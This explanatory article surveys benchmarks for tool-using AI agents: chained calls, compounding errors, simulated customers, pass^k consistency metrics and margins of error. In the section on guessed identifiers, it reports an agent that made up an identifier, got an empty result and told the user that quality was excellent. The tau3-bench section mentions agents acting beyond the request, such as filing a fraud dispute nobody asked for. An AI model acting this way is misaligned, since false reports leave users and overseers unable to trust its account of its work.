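- Parallel calls don't depend on each other. If a customer wants delivery quotes for a kettle and a lamp, the agent can request them in either order or both at once.
- Chained calls do, like `find_orders` and `refund_order`.
- Calls to several servers use tools from different services, such as a calendar and a mail program. They can be parallel or chained.
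- Conversation turns can each take ten calls or none.

One step can depend on another without using its output. Lu and colleagues built ToolSandbox partly around dependencies of this kind, in which one call changes the state that another relies on. For example, sending a text message fails unless the phone's cellular service is on, but the call that turns it on returns no value used in the message. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) separates nested calls, where one call's output becomes the next call's argument, from multi-hop questions, where an earlier result may only help the agent decide what to do next.

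The number of servers a task uses is a poor indicator of whether its steps depend on each other. According to Bandi and colleagues, 98.6% of MCP-Atlas tasks need two or more servers. But in the task about Jane Castleman's paper and the advertising campaigns, the arXiv search and the Notion search don't depend on each other.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-AgentBench*, varied the two properties separately, with 100 questions for each combination. These are the pass rates in percent for three of the agents they tested:

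| Agent | One server: single call | Parallel | Chained | Several servers: single call | Parallel | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 78 | 69 | 69 | 68 | 54 | 50 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61 | 54 | 52 | 74 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 41 | 25 | 38 | 12 | 15 |

For the two stronger agents, chained calls were barely harder than parallel ones. Each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, and the multi-server questions also came with a larger choice of tools, so the table can't isolate the effect of crossing servers. On TRAJECT-Bench, He and colleagues found that Claude-4 answered 90.5% of simply worded parallel requests correctly and 81.3% of chained ones. Indirect wording caused a much larger drop.

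### Which failures spread

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle also asks what it would cost to send two new ones to New York, and wants an email with her refund number and the price. The task takes four calls:

```
find_orders ------> refund_order ------+

+----> send_email
delivery_quote ------------------------+
```

An arrow means that a call needs the result of an earlier one.

| Call that goes wrong | Calls it spoils | Calls that can still be right |
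|---|---|---|
| `find_orders` | `refund_order`, `send_email` | `delivery_quote` |
| `refund_order` | `send_email` | `find_orders`, `delivery_quote` |
| `delivery_quote` | `send_email` | `find_orders`, `refund_order` |
| `send_email` | None | The other three |

If the quote fails, the customer still gets her money back. If the agent takes the wrong order number from `find_orders`, it wrongly refunds the lamp and then emails her about it. A grader that requires everything to be right fails both attempts.

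The depth of such a graph is the number of arrows on its longest path, which is two here. A second delivery quote would add a call but would not increase the depth.

### Twenty steps at 95%

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which success falls to one half:

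H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 14-step task. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has the same chance on a 69-step task. On a benchmark with short tasks, the gap between these agents would be smaller. They would score 86% and 97% on three-step tasks, but 36% and 82% on 20-step tasks.

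The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely, and that the agent never corrects itself. To see how much independence matters, take three agents that each get 95% of the steps right on a set of 20-step tasks:

- One makes its mistakes at random and completes 36% of the tasks.
- Another gets every step right in 19 tasks out of 20 and every step wrong in the remaining one, so it completes 95%.
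- The third always fails at the one hard step in each task and completes none.

*LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles that models solve without tools, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, and it attributed much of the difficulty of long tasks to this pattern.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total, adding one word's number per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain more or fewer errors. Models made more errors when their earlier answers contained more of them. Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a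 single turn.

An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes raises its effective accuracy per step from 95% to 97.5%, and its success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 60%. Whether it notices a mistake depends partly on whether the tool returns an error. A call to refund an order that doesn't exist returns one, but a call to refund the wrong item can go through.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures don't show how often agents recover from errors, because the sample contained only failures. Runs in which an agent caught its mistake would mostly have succeeded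 and so been left out.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a plot of success against task length can't support this conclusion, because it mixes easy and hard tasks.

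For example, suppose an agent has a constant accuracy of 99% per step on half of the tasks and 80% on the other half. It would complete about 51% of the ten-step tasks and 41% of the 20-step tasks. If we fitted a single rate to these scores, accuracy per step would appear to rise from 93% over the first ten steps to 98% over the next ten. This happens because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by step ten, not because the agent improves as it goes along. Running each task several times can help separate the two explanations, because it shows whether the failures fall on the same tasks.

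All this makes it risky to extrapolate from a benchmark's average length. Naik and colleagues describe VAKRA's multi-hop tasks as chains of two to five steps, but the test set averages 2.04 calls per task, so very few can need more than two. Its overall score is therefore almost no evidence of how an agent handles five-step chains, let alone 20-step ones. MCP-Atlas's reference solutions are longer, averaging 9.8 calls. Toolathlon's average 13.5, counting only the successful ones that *PhGPO* (2026) kept for its experiments. Scores broken down by length are more useful than either average.

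### Live API-Bench: one question, three sets of tools

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) creates chained tasks with reliable answers and little manual work. It starts from BIRD-SQL, a collection of questions that people wrote about real databases, each paired with a query in the database language SQL that answers it. A program breaks each query into parts and turns the parts into tool calls. If the calls return the same result as the original query, the task goes into the benchmark with that result as the ground truth.

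The benchmark has more than 2,500 tools across 11 databases, in three formulations. For the question "Which delivered orders cost more than $50?", an invented example, they would look roughly like this:

```
SLOT   filter_data(column="status", condition="equal_to", value="delivered")
       filter_data(column="total", condition="greater_than", value=50)
       retrieve_data(column="order_id")

SEL    select_data_equal_to(column="status", value="delivered")
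       select_data_greater_than(column="total", value=50)
       get_order_id()

REST   GET /orders/delivered?min_total=50
```

SLOT has seven general tools, and the hard part is filling in their arguments, or slots. SEL turns many of those arguments into separate tools, so each call is simpler but there are more tools to choose from. REST has a specific web address for every kind of question, and one call is enough. In SLOT and SEL, the test software saves the table from each step to a file, and the next step works on that table.

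Elder and colleagues first had ten models write out all their calls in advance, without seeing any results. They then turned four of the models into interactive agents, which make one call at a time and read the response before deciding on the next. These are the best completion rates:

| Formulation | Tools available per question | Calls per question | Calls written in advance | Interactive agent |
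|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 | 7% (DeepSeek-V3) | 15% (GPT-4o) |
| SEL | 49 | 2.9 | 16% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 17% (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| REST | 125 | 1 | 47% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 50% (GPT-4o) |

The paper's summary gives completion rates of 7–47%, rising to 50% for interactive agents. These are the best results in each formulation, and several models completed none of the SLOT tasks. The 47% and 50% both come from REST, which needs only one call, so they don't measure multi-step ability. The best result on chained calls was 17%.

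The gap between REST and the other two, SLOT and SEL, reflects more than the effect of chaining. Most SLOT failures happened because models didn't write the sequence of calls in the required format. The tool descriptions also differ. When Elder and colleagues replaced the names of tools and arguments with uninformative ones, the agents' performance fell by only about 3% on REST, where detailed descriptions remained, but dropped to almost zero on SLOT and SEL.

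"Live" means that the tools really run when an agent calls them during the test. They run on local copies of fixed databases, so the answers don't change and no outside company can switch the service off. The data can't change during an attempt either, because BIRD-SQL contains only queries that read data. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent finds the right order, but not whether it issues the refund.

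The models in that study date from 2024. VAKRA, a successor from the same group at IBM, has more than 8,000 tools, and its grader accepts other routes to the required information. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 50.0% on SLOT, 51.0% on SEL and 70.4% on the one-call tasks. On the one-call tasks, it chose the right tool in 92.8% of cases, and both the right tool and the right argument values in 81.8%. In about 11% of cases, it made the right call but still gave a wrong answer, usually by adding something that wasn't in the tool's response.

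### FuncBenchGen: setting the length and depth

To measure the effect of chaining by itself, a benchmark has to change the chain and keep everything else the same. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, do this with FuncBenchGen, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their program generates a new task for each test:

1. It draws a random graph of functions with a chosen number of required calls and a chosen depth.
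2. It adds distractors, functions that the task doesn't need.
3. It gives every function a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`, and every variable a random three-digit value.
4. The model receives the list of functions, one or more starting values and the name of the variable to find. It doesn't see the graph.

The model has to work out the order of the calls from the types of the inputs and outputs. If `func_yep` produces a value of type `beo` and subtype `dej`, and `func_ayj` needs one, the model has to call `func_yep` first. A function returns the correct value only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number, with no error message.

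No model can have memorized the answers, because the tasks don't exist until the test begins. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles.

GPT-5 did best of the seven models, all from 2025. It solved 72.5% of tasks with five required calls, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with 20. Its success rate fell faster than it would have if its accuracy per call had stayed constant. At the accuracy implied by the five-call tasks, it would have solved 53% of the ten-call tasks and 28% of the 20-call tasks.

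Greater depth made tasks harder even when the number of calls stayed the same. Among tasks that required ten calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth one, where nine independent calls supply the inputs for a tenth, but less than 30% at depths between four and eight. The number of calls alone is therefore not enough to show how hard a benchmark's tasks are.

Connected distractors were the most harmful because they accept the output of a required function and so look like a plausible next step. Unconnected distractors had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did slightly better with them than with no distractors. That may be chance, since some comparisons use few tasks. Only 20 five-call tasks had no distractors, for example.

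The errors were mostly in keeping track of values. GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist. About 80% of its faulty calls used a value it hadn't obtained yet, and the rest used a wrong one. Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each response also repeated every value found so far. This added no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks with connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Developers could do the same for real tools.

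FuncBenchGen's abstract functions leave out much of what makes real tools easier or harder to use. Real tools have names like `refund_order` that show what they are for, and they often return errors that help the agent correct itself. The benchmark is easier in other ways, because the agent never has to decide which of two customers called Davis is the right one or find the one relevant line in a long response, and no call changes anything. Maekawa and colleagues also leave conditions ("if the refund fails, offer a voucher") and repetition for future work. FuncBenchGen is therefore good for measuring how depth affects a model, but its percentages don't predict how often the model would succeed with a shop's real tools.

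### Does a long reference path mean a long task?

In FuncBenchGen, an agent can hardly skip a required call, because it would have to guess a random three-digit number. Most benchmarks have no such protection, so a task whose reference path has five calls might be solvable in two.

An agent may be able to skip steps in a task because it already knows some of the answers. *ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) has 995 questions, each with a chain of three to seven tools written for it. One question is on which day of the week the inventor of the Hornsby oil engine was born. The reference path finds the inventor, then his date of birth, then the weekday. A model that already knows the inventor was Herbert Akroyd Stuart can skip at least the first call, and a random guess at the weekday has a one in seven chance of being right.

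Ye and colleagues also tested the models without any tools:

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct when told to use them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.1% | 38.1% |
| Average of 14 models | 19.8% | 32.1% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored almost the same with and without the tools, so its 38.1% is a poor measure of how well it chains calls. Newer models probably already know more of the answers, so this problem is likely to get worse for a benchmark with a fixed set of questions about public facts.

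The number of steps a task needs also depends on the available tools. In one task from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), the agent looks up a place's coordinates and then uses them to find its telephone number. When the researchers added a tool that finds the number from the name, the agent needed only one call. Live API-Bench's REST tools shorten a whole set of questions in the same way. In a case from *MCPVerse* (2025), Claude-4-Sonnet failed on the annotated path because it gave an access setting in the wrong format. With more tools available, it fetched the data another way and completed the task.

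Guessing an identifier is a riskier shortcut. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, an agent might guess A-17 and refund the kettle without looking up the order. Such guesses usually go wrong. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory system in which an agent was asked about defects at a bonding station. It made up an identifier, got an empty result and reported that quality was excellent. A benchmark would pass that report if there happened to be no defects. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

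A short trajectory can reflect a failed attempt rather than a shortcut. *VTC-Bench* (2026), which tests chains of image tools, found that Gemini-3.0-Flash usually made one or two calls where the reference had four to six, and attributes this to the model stopping too early. On MCP-Atlas, o3-pro made no tool calls in 40% of the tasks it failed. Telling shortcuts from failures requires looking at the successful attempts.

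Benchmark designers can make sure before release that tasks need several dependent steps. They can run several strong models without tools and remove the questions the models answer correctly, use random identifiers, and read any successful attempt that is shorter than the reference. If one of those attempts legitimately reached the result in two calls, the task needs at most two, however many the annotator used.

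## Simulated users and repeated attempts

A customer who wants a refund rarely includes everything the agent needs in her first message. To test whether an agent can get the missing details, τ-bench and its successors use a language model to play the customer, because it can answer the agent's questions cheaply and hundreds of times over. The model's wording varies between attempts, so an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. These benchmarks therefore also measure consistency.

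### What the simulated user knows

In the original τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customer. Its prompt contains the hidden instructions for the task, written as a short description of a person. Mei Davis, who wants to return her water bottle, has a ZIP code, a list of wishes and a mood: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." A conversation then works like this:

1. The simulated user opens with a request in its own words.
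2. The agent calls tools or writes a reply. The program passes on only the reply, so the user never sees the tool calls or what they returned.
3. The user model rereads its instructions and the conversation and writes the next message. Ideally it gives each fact only when the agent needs it, such as the ZIP code when the agent asks who she is.
4. The conversation ends when the user writes the closing marker or the agent has taken 30 actions.

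The simulated user, like a customer in a chat window, therefore cannot check whether the agent has returned the bottle when it says it has.

Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user. The instructions and the database stay the same across attempts, but the wording of the conversation changes, and a good agent should handle the different wordings.

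Yao and colleagues also list weaknesses of the simulated user. It doesn't know the shop's rules, and it can be careless. In one conversation, the agent recommends the wrong lamp and the user accepts it without checking its features. They argue that real customers do this too, and that the agent has to handle them. That's reasonable for the lamp, because the agent had been told which features mattered. The argument is weaker when the simulated user contradicts its own instructions, because the grader then checks for an outcome that nobody asked for.

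### When the user has tools too

Mei Davis can only talk, but someone whose phone has stopped working also has to do things a support agent can't do for her, such as restarting it. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 to test how well an agent and a user cooperate on such tasks. Its new telecom domain gives the agent 13 tools for the phone company's records and the simulated user 30 tools for a simulated phone (Barres, Dong et al., 2025). The user can look at the status bar or switch off airplane mode. The agent can enable roaming on the account, but it can change the phone only by telling the user what to do.

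A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, tool calls that repair it and checks that confirm the repair. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The program verifies that the listed repairs solve each task and that no task is solved until all its repairs have been applied. This avoids many of the kinds of errors found in the airline tasks, whose answer keys were written by people.

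GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. To find out why, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three settings:

- In the default setting, the agent and the user each control their own tools.
- In the "no-user" setting, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls both sets of tools.
- In the "oracle plan" setting, the agent has to work with the user but receives the full list of necessary tool calls in advance.

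GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower in the default setting than in the no-user setting, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Both models did better with the oracle plan than in the default setting, and o4-mini gained more. So both models did worse when they had to work through another person, and both also had trouble working out what to do.

The drop reflects more than the difficulty of communicating, because the no-user agent also receives the criteria for success, which the default agent has to infer, and doesn't depend on a simulated user who may make mistakes. Long tasks are also hard for reasons other than coordination. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, success in the default setting was close to zero, and the advantage of working alone was less than 20 points, compared with 30–40 points on short tasks.

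Some telecom tasks give the simulated user a personality. The "easy" user is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with her phone, and the "hard" one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Agents did better with the administrator. Surprisingly, users with no described personality were about as difficult as the librarian, or more so, which means that leaving out the persona doesn't provide a neutral baseline.

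### How often the simulated user makes mistakes

Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The annotators looked for turns where the simulated user broke its instructions, misused a tool or said something unnatural. A critical error is one that makes the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | With a critical error | With only harmless errors | Total |
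|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The paper's table lists three critical errors for telecom, but according to its caption there were none. Barres and colleagues credit the improvement to the user's tools. A simulated phone shows whether airplane mode is on, so the model playing the user doesn't have to invent an answer. The fall in total errors is large enough to be convincing, but the fall in critical errors, from six conversations to three, could easily be chance.

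If critical errors by the simulated user cause 12% of retail conversations to fail, even a flawless agent would score only 88%. The best agents now score above 80%, so these errors could cause a large share of their remaining failures, unless newer user models make fewer mistakes.

### Changing the customer

The choice of user model also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer:

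| Simulated user | GPT-4o's success rate, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent's score rose by almost nine points even though the agent didn't change. Sonnet 4.5 may follow the instructions better, or it may have seen τ-bench in its training data, and Seshadri and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Either way, scores obtained with different user models aren't directly comparable, so a company that reports a τ-bench score should name the user model.

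The simulated user's personality can matter even more. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for online shopping support, varied three traits of its simulated user with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with a calm, patient and clear customer. Changing one trait at a time reduced this to 55.0% for an angry customer, 48.1% for an impatient one and 45.0% for a vague one. Changing all three reduced it to 40.0%. The experiment used 20 tasks chosen because personality strongly influenced their results, so the drop on an ordinary set of tasks would probably be smaller.

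He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, extended τ-bench with τ-Trait, whose simulated users can be impatient, incoherent or skeptical. They report that even small shifts in these traits can sharply lower an agent's performance. Two of τ-Trait's domains are very small, with 18 tasks in telecom and 20 in telehealth according to Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *CAST*, so each task accounts for at least five percentage points of its domain's score.

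### Comparisons with real people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with people. In the larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer.

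The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. With most general-purpose models as the user it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. The models were more helpful customers than the people were:

| Share of the user's messages that... | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
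| proposed a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered the same question in full sentences and added that the customer didn't remember the order number, and the conversation took three turns.

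More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined behavior, task outcomes and survey ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5 scored 72.4, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist.

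The 63.6% is only a rough guide to how the agent would do with real customers. The participants were playing a part from written instructions, and anyone who forgot an item would fail the task, a mistake real customers can't make because they have no instructions. Zhou and colleagues used a language-model judge to filter out poor role-playing, but some mistakes will have got through. The participants could also see traces of the agent's reasoning and tool calls in the chat interface, which the simulated user can't.

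Seshadri and colleagues provide evidence that such mistakes matter. They had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulated user. Some of these errors are the ambiguity and misunderstanding that agents face in practice, and others occur because the user is playing a role.

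Their results also differ by task difficulty. They chose the 18 tasks according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated user in five attempts. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. The second result is partly a selection effect, though selection can't easily explain the first. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so agents will tend to do better on later attempts at tasks chosen for five failures, whoever the user is.

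The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of conversations) than with American speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age range. A benchmark with one simulated customer can't measure such a gap.

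Because each study tested only one agent with people, they show that success rates change when people replace the simulator, but not whether the ranking of agents changes. If every agent loses about 14 points, a leaderboard is still useful for choosing between them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

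### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers of coding models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense when a program can test every attempt and keep one that works. But a shop whose agent refunds the wrong order can't discard that attempt and keep a later one. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

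Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. With C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b things from a, or zero if b is larger than a, the estimates are:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

The first formula counts how many groups of k attempts contain only successes. The second counts the groups that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1. For a single task with six successes in eight attempts:

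- pass^1 = 6/8 = 0.75
- pass^4 = C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 ≈ 0.21
- pass@4 = 1 − C(2, 4) / C(8, 4) = 1 − 0/70 = 1

There were only two failures, so any group of four attempts must include a success. The counting formula avoids the bias that comes from estimating pass^4 as 0.75⁴, which is about 0.32. The 0.75 is itself an estimate from eight attempts, and raising a noisy estimate to the fourth power gives a result that is too high on average.

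pass^k separates agents that an average score treats as equal. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of 75%. If it instead had a 75% chance on every task, its pass^4 would be 32%.

In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61.2% on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly presented this as a sign of unreliability. If GPT-4o had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61.2%. Real agents fall between these extremes, and GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks but erratic on others.

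The ranking of models can change with k. In Saeidi and colleagues' retail tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a pass^1 of 35.0% and a pass^4 of 13.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained with feedback on individual actions scored lower on pass^1 (26.1%) but higher on pass^4 (16.5%). The pass^4 lead is only about four tasks, so it needs confirmation on a larger set.

pass^k also magnifies the simulated user's mistakes. If critical errors struck 12% of conversations at random, a flawless agent would have a pass^1 of 88%, a pass^4 of 60% and a pass^8 of 36%. The effect is smaller if the errors keep occurring on the same tasks, but a low pass^8 alone doesn't prove that the agent is inconsistent.

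### ThinkingBox-Bench: twenty attempts at each task

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a more recent and much larger test of consistency. ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks for five fictional businesses, including a travel company and an auto insurer. In one task, a simulated hotel guest asks for a quiet room and gives her booking reference and exact preference only when the agent asks. A program compares the final records with the expected ones, and a language model judges only whether the agent said that the request was subject to availability.

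Microsoft tested 12 models and ran every task 20 times, or 10,140 attempts per model. These are three of the results:

| Model | pass^1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

When n and k are both 20, the formulas become simple counts. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks, failed all 20 on 45, and had mixed results on the other 334. For those 334 tasks, about two thirds of the benchmark, a single attempt would have been a poor guide to whether it could do the task reliably.

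Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same average. But Opus passed every attempt on 70 tasks, compared with 16 for Kimi, while Kimi solved 72 more tasks than Opus at least once. On the tasks it handles well, Opus would be the safer choice for a business that acts on the first attempt. Kimi would suit work where someone can check several attempts and discard the bad ones.

In 77.5% of the failed attempts, on average, the agent ran into a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup and didn't recover. Microsoft doesn't report how often the simulated user made mistakes, so we don't know how many of the inconsistent results those mistakes caused.

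### The margin of error on 50 tasks

Even with a perfect grader and a perfect simulated user, a small benchmark gives an uncertain score, because another set of tasks of the same kind might have been easier or harder. With one attempt per task, the 95% margin of error for a success rate p on n tasks is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 60% on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136, or about 14 points either way. The agent's success rate on airline tasks in general could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

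| Task set | Tasks | Margin around a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Trait, telecom | 18 | ±23 points |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | ±14 points |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 | ±9 points |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | 507 | ±4 points |

Repeating the tasks reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing each airline task, four attempts at each would cut the margin from 14 points to 7. If it always passes 30 tasks and always fails the other 20, further attempts repeat the same results and the margin stays at 14.

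Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise than these margins imply, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, but a lead of one or two tasks is still too small to show that one agent is better. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which no longer adds new models, the top eight entries range from 56% to 48%, a difference of four tasks. Each entry is based on one run, and a second run could easily change their order. The costs differ far more clearly. One of the two entries tied for first cost $11 to run, and an entry one task behind cost $180.

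### Where τ scores stand

The original domains no longer separate the best models well. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, frontier models routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

In March 2026, τ³-bench added a harder banking domain. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents, and some of its tools are described only in those documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests affect each other, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order. Later, it has to reject a customer's claim that contradicts the rules.

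| Best model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch: GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Latest figures from Sierra: GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The 12-point rise may not be due entirely to a better model, because the later tests also used the maximum reasoning effort and let each model choose among several search methods. GPT-5.5 did search more precisely, with 9.1 queries per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty. At launch, the best score was only about 40% even when Sierra gave the agent the right documents. A common mistake is to do everything the customer asked and then something she didn't, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only wanted a new card. OpenAI and other companies have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so 37.4% is probably no longer the best a model can do.

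The other addition, *τ-Voice*, has the simulated user speak. It covers 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, and the caller may have an accent, interrupt the agent or phone from a noisy café. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. That comparison exaggerates the effect of speech, because GPT-5 could reason at length before replying. According to Sierra, text models without such reasoning complete about 54%, slightly more than the best voice agent with clean audio. Realistic audio lowers the completion rate further, and the failures often happen at the start of the call. If the agent mishears one letter of the customer's name or email address, it can't find her account or complete the task.

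## Simulated tools, sandboxes and replicas

Besides a customer, a benchmark needs something to answer the agent's tool calls. Testing a refund agent on a real shop would pay out real money, so benchmarks usually imitate the shop. Suppose the agent mistakenly calls `refund_order` on A-17 a second time:

| What produces the response | Response to the second refund | What the designer has to supply |
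|---|---|---|
| A language model | Probably an error, if the model takes the first refund into account | A description of the tool |
| Simplified code | Whatever the programmer decided | A program and a database |
| A replica of a commercial service | The real service's error, if the copy is accurate | A program and a database that match the service |

The effort increases from top to bottom. According to *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), programmed tools are more common in evaluation than in training because building a reliable set usually takes a lot of manual work.

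### ToolAlpaca: a language model in every role

Tang and colleagues started ToolAlpaca with the names and short introductions of 500 web services, picked at random from a list of more than 1,400. For each one, ChatGPT wrote a description, a list of functions with their inputs and outputs, and a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format that programs can read. For a public holiday service, the functions were `getHolidays`, `searchHolidays` and `getHolidayDetails`. The real service didn't have to offer these functions, or even work. After filtering, 426 tools remained.

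Three language-model roles then produced the cases:

1. The user reads a tool's documentation and writes ten requests for it. It also answers questions if the assistant needs more details.
2. The assistant chooses a function and its arguments.
3. A format and parameter check comes first. Then the tool executor reads the OpenAPI specification and the call, and writes a response.
4. The assistant makes further calls until it can answer the user.

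ChatGPT simulated the user and the tool. GPT-3.5 acted as the assistant because ChatGPT sometimes broke the required output format. Tang and colleagues discarded cases that had more than five steps, lacked a relevant call, or contained output that a program couldn't parse. This left 3,938 cases, averaging 1.66 steps each.

In the human check, the annotator judged 80% of the action sequences and final answers accurate, 88% of the requests solvable and 92% of the tool responses effective. The 92% measures plausibility, because ChatGPT had made up the functions and in many cases there was no real response to compare with. The tools also had no database behind them, so a booking made in one call might not still exist in the next.

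The main advantage of this method is variety. When Tang and colleagues increased the number of tools in the training data from 10 to 400 while keeping the number of cases the same, a 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51 to 70. Researchers still use the method for training. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a free 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and evaluates the results.

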